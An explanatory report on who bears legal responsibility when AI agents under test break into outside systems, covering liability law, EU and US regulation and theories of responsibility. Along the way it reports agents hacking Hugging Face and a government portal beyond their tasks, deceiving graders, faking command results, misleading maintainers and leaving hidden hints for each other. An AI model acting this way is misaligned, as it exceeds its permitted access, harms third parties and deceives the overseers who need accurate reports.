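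Hacking tests on models without safeguards are certainly uncommon, but it is less clear whether they remain dangerous when carefully managed. Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins at Irregular would have happened on a sealed network, which suggests that ordinary care would have been enough to prevent them. The argument for strict liability is stronger for OpenAI's test, which did have a barrier, because the agents found a flaw in it that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had also ignored several warnings, so a court might decide that it simply had not been careful.

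The type of harm is again a problem. American strict liability for dangerous activities covers injury and physical damage to property, and a copied database is neither. England's nearest equivalent, the rule in Rylands v Fletcher (1868), covers dangerous things that escape from one person's land and damage another's. Neither rule would help the outsider in the example much unless a court extended it. Both would be more useful to someone hurt because an agent had shut down a hospital's or power company's systems.

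### Is a model under test a product?

Manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products, and in the US injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers. One difficulty is that product liability developed around physical goods, but plaintiffs now use it against AI companies. The Tech Justice Law Project describes a case in which a father is suing OpenAI over his son's death after conversations with ChatGPT, and his claims include strict product liability. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

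The public could use those products, but the model in the example was still unreleased. In 1963, California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that they put on the market knowing that people would use them without inspecting them for defects. The developer could therefore argue that it had not yet put the model on the market and that the outside test was an inspection to find defects before it did.

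The outsider could reply that the developer had handed the model to another company for use in its business, and that American law does not require a sale. The outsider could also argue that the public was already exposed to the model once it reached the internet. That exposure explains why the harm was serious, but it does not show that the developer had distributed the model.

Some cases are less clear because a tester may use a released model with its safeguards off. For example, OpenAI's customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version with reduced refusals that helped attack Hugging Face. A court would have to decide whether the altered version was the same product as the released one.

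#### The EU's new directive

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, which covers AI systems. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so it covers none of the 2026 incidents.

The directive makes it easier to prove a claim:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
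- A court can also presume a defect or its connection with the harm when technical complexity makes either of them excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.
- Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after sale from updates or from other changes under their control.
- Claimants can recover for the destruction or corruption of data, as well as for injury, psychological harm and damaged property.

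The first two changes address a problem for outsiders, who rarely have the transcripts. But the directive would not help the company in the example, because only individuals can claim and the rule on data excludes data used for professional purposes. The rule also covers only data that a product destroys or corrupts, and the model just made a copy. If an agent deleted a person's family photographs, that person would have a much better claim.

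The developer could also have a defence if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence would probably cover a model that only a tester has used. The directive therefore protects people harmed by released agents much better than people harmed by agents under test.

The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The UK is outside the EU and keeps its product liability law from 1987.

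### When the tester is a government

If the tester is AISI, which is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the outsider could sue the government in an English court. Since 1947, people have been able to sue the British government for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. The outsider would still face the usual difficulty of recovering purely financial losses. The government itself generally cannot be prosecuted, though its officials can.

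An American outsider would probably do better suing in England than in the United States. US courts cannot usually hear claims against foreign states, except over some injuries inside the United States. Judges have interpreted that exception narrowly in hacking cases. In 2017 an appeals court in Washington refused to let an American sue Ethiopia over spyware on a computer in Maryland, because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad. A US claim over an AISI agent that ran on British machines and broke into a server in Ohio would face the same difficulty.

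If the tester were CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, the outsider would have to claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act. They would first file a claim with the agency, and could sue only if the agency refused it or took more than six months to decide. The government is not liable for policy choices, even bad ones. A decision to allow internet access to make a test realistic might count as such a choice, but an engineer's failure to follow a written rule about checking the network would not. The Act also excludes the negligence of independent contractors, so the government could escape liability for a mistake by a private tester it hired.

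A private tester has none of these protections unless it works for a government, so the outsider's chance of recovering the same losses may depend on who ran the test.

### Indemnities and insurance

A contract between the developer and the tester can decide who finally pays. Suppose the tester agrees to indemnify the developer for up to $50,000 in losses from any flaw in the test environment. The outsider wins $100,000 and collects it all from the developer, which has more money. The developer can then recover only $50,000 from the tester, even though the jury assigned the tester 70% of the fault.

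The outsider never signed that contract, so it cannot limit what the outsider may claim. An indemnity also covers only what the company that gave it can pay. If the tester went bankrupt, the developer would bear the whole loss.

A developer could instead promise to pay outsiders directly. ISACA's *Software Liability at a Tipping Point* mentions that the Chinese carmaker BYD has accepted financial liability for accidents that happen while its cars drive themselves. A similar promise about agents under test would spare victims most of the arguments about duty and financial loss. None of the developers whose models broke into outsiders' systems in 2026 appears to have made one.

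Insurance could pay some of these bills, but companies should check that their policies cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The outsider's own cyber insurance might be its quickest source of money. An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, so an insurer may bring the first damages case over an AI agent.

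Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask their model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms for notice of any incident that starts in a vendor's environment and reaches theirs, even if they have no contract with that vendor. Such a clause gives a company evidence and time, which matters because a victim has two years to sue under the CFAA, normally counted from the break-in or from when the victim discovers the damage. An outsider without any such contract, like most of those in the 2026 incidents, would depend on the organisation it might want to sue to notify it voluntarily.

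### The cases so far

All three lawsuits are in San Francisco Superior Court.

| Filed in 2026 | Who sued | Defendants | Main allegation | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | LASST | OpenAI | Its agents broke California's anti-hacking law | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents |
| 12 November | The Alliance for Secure AI and three other groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit | They knowingly built technology that they cannot control | A block on the development of their models |
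| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, penalties and the return of profits |

LASST's case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face is not a party. LASST does not own the computers that the agents attacked, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money but not damages. LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself, and it argues that it did because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this part of the case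 more plausible. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The suit against five developers is much more ambitious. It relies partly on their executives' warnings about catastrophic risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Those warnings help to show that the companies foresaw danger in general, but a court would want much more specific evidence of what is likely to go wrong before halting a whole industry.

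The state's case is the strongest of the three. The attorney general does not need to have suffered a loss, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled about safety, the total could be enormous.

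A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California has used such claims before against the makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but applying them to AI tests would be new. The state has to show that a risk to everyone with an internet connection counts as harm to the community, when the known break-ins affected a limited number of organisations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be true, but other companies' break-ins do not excuse OpenAI's. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Even if the state wins, the penalties would go to the government, not to Hugging Face.

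The Australian government could become the first victim to take OpenAI to court. In June an OpenAI agent got into restricted files on a government health statistics portal while it was researching public medical spending, not taking a hacking test. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told Australia only on 10 September, in a message to a public email inbox, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "legal consequences", and officials considered involving the federal police.

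Australian prosecutors would face much the same obstacle as those in Britain, because the country's basic offence of accessing restricted data also requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on public spending. People did, however, decide to delay telling the government.

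## What do AI safety laws and public commitments require of each organisation?

Victims can sue only after an agent has harmed them, but safety laws give organisations duties in advance, and governments can enforce those duties even if no victim comes forward. As of December 2026, these laws mostly bind developers. Some call for developers to use outside testers or auditors, but none sets rules for how a private company like Irregular must contain a model it is testing.

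### The roles in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. The EU amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current roles:

- A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and releases it in the EU under its own name. This is usually the developer.
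- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use one privately, outside their work, do not count.
- A provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" has extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

An outside tester has no role of its own. It might count as a deployer because it uses the model, but that would give it few duties, since most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. Their deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they discover a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately.

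These duties would help with agents, but an agent that writes code or searches the web is not usually classed as high-risk. The July amendments also postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards that companies need to comply were late.

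The Act can also move duties along the supply chain. If a business buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the business becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then share technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments added fines for failing to cooperate.

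The Act would entitle the business in the example to be told about an agent's failure modes. Testers of frontier models have no equivalent right, so the Act did not entitle Irregular or AISI to a warning about Mythos 5.

The Act does regulate one kind of outside assessor, the notified body, which a government authorises to check high-risk systems. Some of these systems need a notified body's approval before they can be sold. A notified body must be independent of the provider and meet cybersecurity requirements. It must also carry liability insurance unless a state accepts the liability. Similar rules for companies that test frontier models would deal with some of the problems of 2026, such as a tester that cannot pay for the damage it causes.

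### Duties for the most powerful models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have four main extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

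The Act doesn't require the evaluator to come from outside the company, but a voluntary code of practice expects it. The EU published the code in 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The code gives evaluators a role in the EU system, but only developers make commitments under it.

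#### What counts as a serious incident?

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in that only copies data does not fit this list easily. The case for including it is strongest when the data are personal records, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and weaker when the data are a company's passwords.

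OpenAI's reports show how unclear the reporting threshold is. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says the company sent the Commission a report about DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Four security researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made 14,666 edits there between May and July, mostly to leave results and hints for each other. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI.

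The code of practice is more precise and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers on 20 July, so it had until 25 July. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so it had until 29 July, if they were serious enough to count. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it met the deadline. Anthropic didn't go public until 30 July, so it might have reported a day late.

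### Does the Act cover tests?

The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before its release in the EU, but this work must still comply with other EU law. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The main question for each 2026 incident is therefore whether the model was already on the EU market, which matters more than where the test took place.

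#### Unreleased models

Anthropic had not released the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into a third party's machine in January, or the research model that scanned 9,000 targets. The Act would apply to those runs only if they counted as real-world testing.

Irregular's test seems unlikely to count as real-world testing under the Act. The Act defines that as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Irregular intended to run a simulation, and it was measuring hacking ability, not legal compliance. The Act also generally requires participants in real-world testing to give informed consent, and no outsider had given it.

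A regulator could argue that the exclusion makes sense only for tests in a laboratory, and that an agent inside a real company's database is no longer in one. This is a reasonable view of what the exclusion is for, but it stretches the definition.

Even if the testing exclusion did not apply, Anthropic might have no duty to report what an unreleased model did. The duty to report incidents falls on providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of such models leaves out those used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

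#### Released models

OpenAI's customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If it was on the EU market at the time, the exclusion would not cover OpenAI's test of it. As with product liability, it is unclear whether the version with fewer refusals counts as the released model. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model did most of the damage.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack by unreleased models alone, for example, might not be. This is a serious weakness because a developer's newest models are often its most capable, and it may test them with fewer safeguards.

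The reporting duty does not depend on who runs the test. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were on the EU market in July, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to report any serious incident their models caused in AISI's test. AISI would have had no such duty.

#### The Commission's investigation

The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

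The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after most of the incidents. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered security and independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

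Outsiders have little part in this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the AI Office's public complaints form excludes the duties specific to general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through another channel, and insiders can report anonymously. If an agent breaks into a company, that company could still write to the Commission, but it has no dedicated way to complain that the developer failed to report the attack.

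### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same basic template, with Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely following those of the other two.

California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that only tests or uses someone else's model has no duties under the law.

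These laws also cover models before release, unlike most of the EU's rules. Large developers in Illinois must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California has a similar rule. These summaries could cover agents like those OpenAI was running in July, but they describe risks in general and do not replace a report of a particular break-in.

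#### Which incidents count?

California requires a report in four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
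4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and none came close to $1 billion in damage, so only deception could have made them reportable. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived the GitHub maintainers, not Anthropic, so that incident would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face attack is more likely to qualify, because OpenAI's agents tried to trick the company's graders and some faked the results of their own commands. The test measured hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably would not apply. OpenAI could still dispute whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

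The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because California keeps these reports out of public records and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

Illinois may define reportable incidents more broadly than California. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists loss of control as reportable without mentioning injury. If that summary is complete, several of the 2026 incidents would count in Illinois but not in California. But the two laws' definitions match closely, so the summary may have left out the injury condition.

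#### When someone else runs the test

California's definition depends on what the model did, not on who was running it, so a developer would have to report a death that its model caused in a tester's environment. But the tester has no duty under these laws to tell the developer, and the reporting period starts only when the developer finds out.

In its incident, AISI discovered the attacks on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. If GPT-5.6 Sol's part had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 18 August, three weeks after AISI discovered the attacks. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 6 August, nine days after the discovery. A shorter legal deadline for developers therefore does little unless the tester also has a deadline for telling the developer, which at present depends on the contract between the two.

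In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In both Illinois and California, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

#### Illinois's audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Lawmakers removed a similar requirement from New York's bill during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

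Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. This rule is stricter than a developer's promise to choose an independent auditor, but it may not exclude every conflict of interest. For example, Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and it is unclear whether that counts as a financial interest in Anthropic.

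Law firms differ on what Illinois's AI safety law requires developers to publish. Crowell & Moring says the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days and give the state the full report on request. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state. A redacted report would be much more useful than a summary alone to someone investigating why a test went wrong.

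An audit might not have caught Irregular's open connection, because the auditor checks what the developer has committed to do. If the developer's framework doesn't mention outside testers' networks, the auditor has little reason to inspect them. State officials could add these networks to their expectations before the first audits.

Illinois's attorney general enforces the state's AI safety law, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the state must also list federal rules or guidance at least as strict as its own, and that complying with those could satisfy the state's requirements.

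### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to keep the ability to block requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use these controls, but the government would not have a switch of its own.

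The department could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended. It could also act if unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Any order would have to be proportionate, so the company might have to disable only one capability.

Some of what OpenAI's agents did in July would arguably meet these conditions. But the bill covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer could argue that an unreleased model earns nothing and is therefore exempt, as it might under the EU's Act. An order would also have come too late to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not realise the agents were its own until a week after the attack.

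The bill has not become law. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it as under consideration, and it does not appear to have had a vote by early December. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

A separate Senate bill from John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that a broad mandate could affect ordinary uses such as search engines and medical software (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

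The Frontier Act, a House bill from July, would let the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN. A licence could include containment rules, and a careless assessor could lose it, but the bill might not require developers' ordinary testers to have one.

### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already has powers it can use with AI developers. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

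The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company knowingly made a false claim that it tested its models in secure environments, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. It could call careless testing unfair if the testing seriously harmed consumers who could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Unfairness would be harder to prove for the 2026 incidents, because most of the known victims were businesses and the harm to consumers is unclear.

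The same powers would cover a private testing company that does business in the United States, but the FTC's known demands have gone to AI companies. The FTC usually has no authority over genuine non-profits, so it probably has none over METR. It also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it.

### The White House accord

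On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before they know exactly what the auditors should check. An auditor could start by reviewing how a company handled the 2026 incidents, but early reports from different companies may be hard to compare.

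The accord puts auditors in place a year earlier than Illinois's law does, but the government has not announced a penalty for missing the deadline. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to show that the promise misled consumers. The accord does not bind testers such as Irregular, but its auditors could ask to see a tester's records if the developer's contract with the tester allows it.

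### Are government testers regulators?

AISI is part of a government department and tests companies' models as a partner, not a regulator. It has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. The UK does not appear to have a general AI safety law that would give it these powers. Anthropic could therefore withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release without breaking any law.

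Because AISI cannot punish developers, they may share more with it, including unfinished safeguards and models with reduced protections. But AISI has to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, and the public depends on those companies' willingness to cooperate. CAISI, its American counterpart, also tests models under voluntary agreements.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider supplies too little information, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. It could not easily use these powers on a model that the provider had never released in the EU, so AISI may sometimes see a dangerous model earlier.

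AISI also has no AI regulator overseeing it. Ordinary British law applies to its tests, and ministers and Parliament can question its work, but none of the laws on frontier developers sets a deadline for it to report incidents. If the UK gave AISI the power to demand access, it would make sense for another body to set containment rules for its tests at the same time.

### When the victim has to report

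Some of the strictest deadlines fall on the organisation that an agent attacks. Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation that holds personal data must tell its regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation usually has to tell them too.

Opus 4.7 downloaded user records from a real company during one of Irregular's tests. If these laws covered that company, it would have had three days from Anthropic's warning to report the breach. A detailed warning from the developer or tester would help it meet that deadline.

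### The rules compared

| Regime | Party bound | Main duties | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Reports "without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Providers report serious incidents; deployers oversee the system, keep logs and tell the provider | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028; providers then have at most 15 days to report | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
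| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions; report incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents; those with over $500 million in revenue also publish a safety framework | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
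| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents; those with over $500 million in revenue also hire an auditor every year | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger; audits from January 2028 | Up to $3 million |
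| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a covered system | Keep the ability to shut it down and obey emergency orders | As soon as practicable after an order | Not in force |
| FTC's consumer protection powers | Most companies doing business in the US | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices; answer subpoenas | Set in each demand | Orders, then fines for breaking them |
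| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | None announced |
| UK agreements with AISI | Developers that choose to take part | Give AISI access to models | None in law | None in law |
| EU and UK data protection law | The organisation holding the personal data, including a victim | Report a breach to the regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | In the EU, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

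## On what principle should responsibility be divided?

Safety laws put most duties on developers, while courts would look for whoever was careless. Neither approach settles how much responsibility each organisation should bear. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have defended four principles for dividing it, which lead to different answers about the tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Four principles

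One principle is that responsibility follows control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how people usually apply this to machines. An operating manual explains what a machine will do, so it passes control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

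Another principle assigns responsibility to whoever created the danger. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues for negligence claims against those who create and manage AI systems. It objects that product liability, or comparing AI to a wild animal, distracts from their conduct. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for developers of the most advanced models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Weil thinks current science cannot predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour, so a court looking for a missing precaution would find none.

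Responsibility could instead follow the choice to run the agent, since whoever starts it wants the benefits and decides to take the risk. Matthias notes that by putting a machine into operation, people signal that they accept responsibility for it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly looks for a basis for human responsibility in the act of starting the system. In the theoretical economic model in De Chiara, Manna and Singh's *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026), making an AI system's operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

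The last principle is purely economic. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The aim is to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, so the party that pays need not have done anything wrong.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider test misleads courts when AI is involved. The doctor, driver or loan officer using an AI system looks like the cheapest avoider because they are the most visible person when something goes wrong, but they have little control over the system. Segal would put liability on the party best placed to observe and manage the system's risks at scale. Signs that a party is in this position include control over the training data, the model's design and the monitoring. For most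 agents, that party would be the developer.

### Where the principles disagree

The table applies each principle to Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models, where nobody meant to allow internet access, and to AISI's July test, where AISI allowed it on purpose.

| Principle | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Irregular for the network, Anthropic for the model and part of the prompt | AISI, which wrote the scope and knew the connection was open |
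| Creating the danger | Anthropic for a capable model without its usual safeguards; Irregular for the open connection | Anthropic and OpenAI for the models; AISI for connecting them to the internet |
| Choosing to run the agent | Irregular, on Anthropic's behalf | AISI |
| Cheapest prevention | Irregular, by testing the connection; Anthropic, by adding a sentence about scope | AISI, by allowing only approved addresses |

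In AISI's test, only the principle about creating danger gives the developers a large share of responsibility. The principle has some merit, because AISI could not correct the training choices that probably contributed to Mythos 5's misbehaviour. A rule based only on who ran the test would leave out part of the cause.

The principles disagree more about Irregular's tests. Asking who chose to run the agent helps little, because neither company chose to run one online. The control principle, applied literally, would excuse both companies, which is strange because either could have found out that the connection was open. In Matthias's account, people are responsible only if they know the facts surrounding their action, and neither company knew about the connection.

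The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a better rule in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Wrong network settings are a common mistake, so ignorance excuses neither company.

Under the principle of cheapest prevention, even the victim could be responsible, since the company that Opus 4.7 broke into could have secured its site better for very little money. But the tester can protect every target at once by checking its own network. Another of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets. If protecting each one cost its owner $5, the owners would have spent $45,000 in total, while the tester's check would have taken a few minutes.

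Calabresi's principle is therefore the best guide to who should act before a test, provided that it includes the costs to everyone at risk. It is a poorer guide to who should pay afterwards, because the organisation with the cheapest precaution may have little money.

### The problem of many hands

When several organisations contribute to an accident, each can blame the others. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson would ask what each person caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely, because blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts responsibility.

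A tester might argue that if it had refused to run a dangerous test, the developer would have hired someone else. Thompson rejects this excuse because every possible tester could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. A tester might also say that a 48-hour deadline left it no choice. Thompson would ask what alternatives it had, such as running fewer simulations or asking for more time. If the developer set the deadline, the developer is responsible for that decision.

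Thompson admits that blaming individuals has limits, because an organisation can do far more harm than any one person's mistake. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that such claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick". In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people together cause an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

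Irregular's tests are an example of fragmentation, because Irregular and Anthropic were responsible for different mistakes that together account for most of what went wrong. Outsiders face the practical difficulty of finding out who did what and then pursuing each company for its part.

Research cited in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that firms may also deliberately create a "problem of many hands" in AI supply chains, involving so many parties that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. A developer could, for example, give its riskiest tests to a small contractor. There is no evidence that any developer did this in 2026, but a rule that let developers pass on responsibility along with the work would reward those that did.

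*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act divides duties by role but leaves no participant with a complete view of the risk. Deployers have to manage risks using information from developers, which may arrive late or lack detail. Companies that make the tools agents use often have no role under the Act. JFrog, whose package software had the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, would probably be one of them.

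### The responsibility gap

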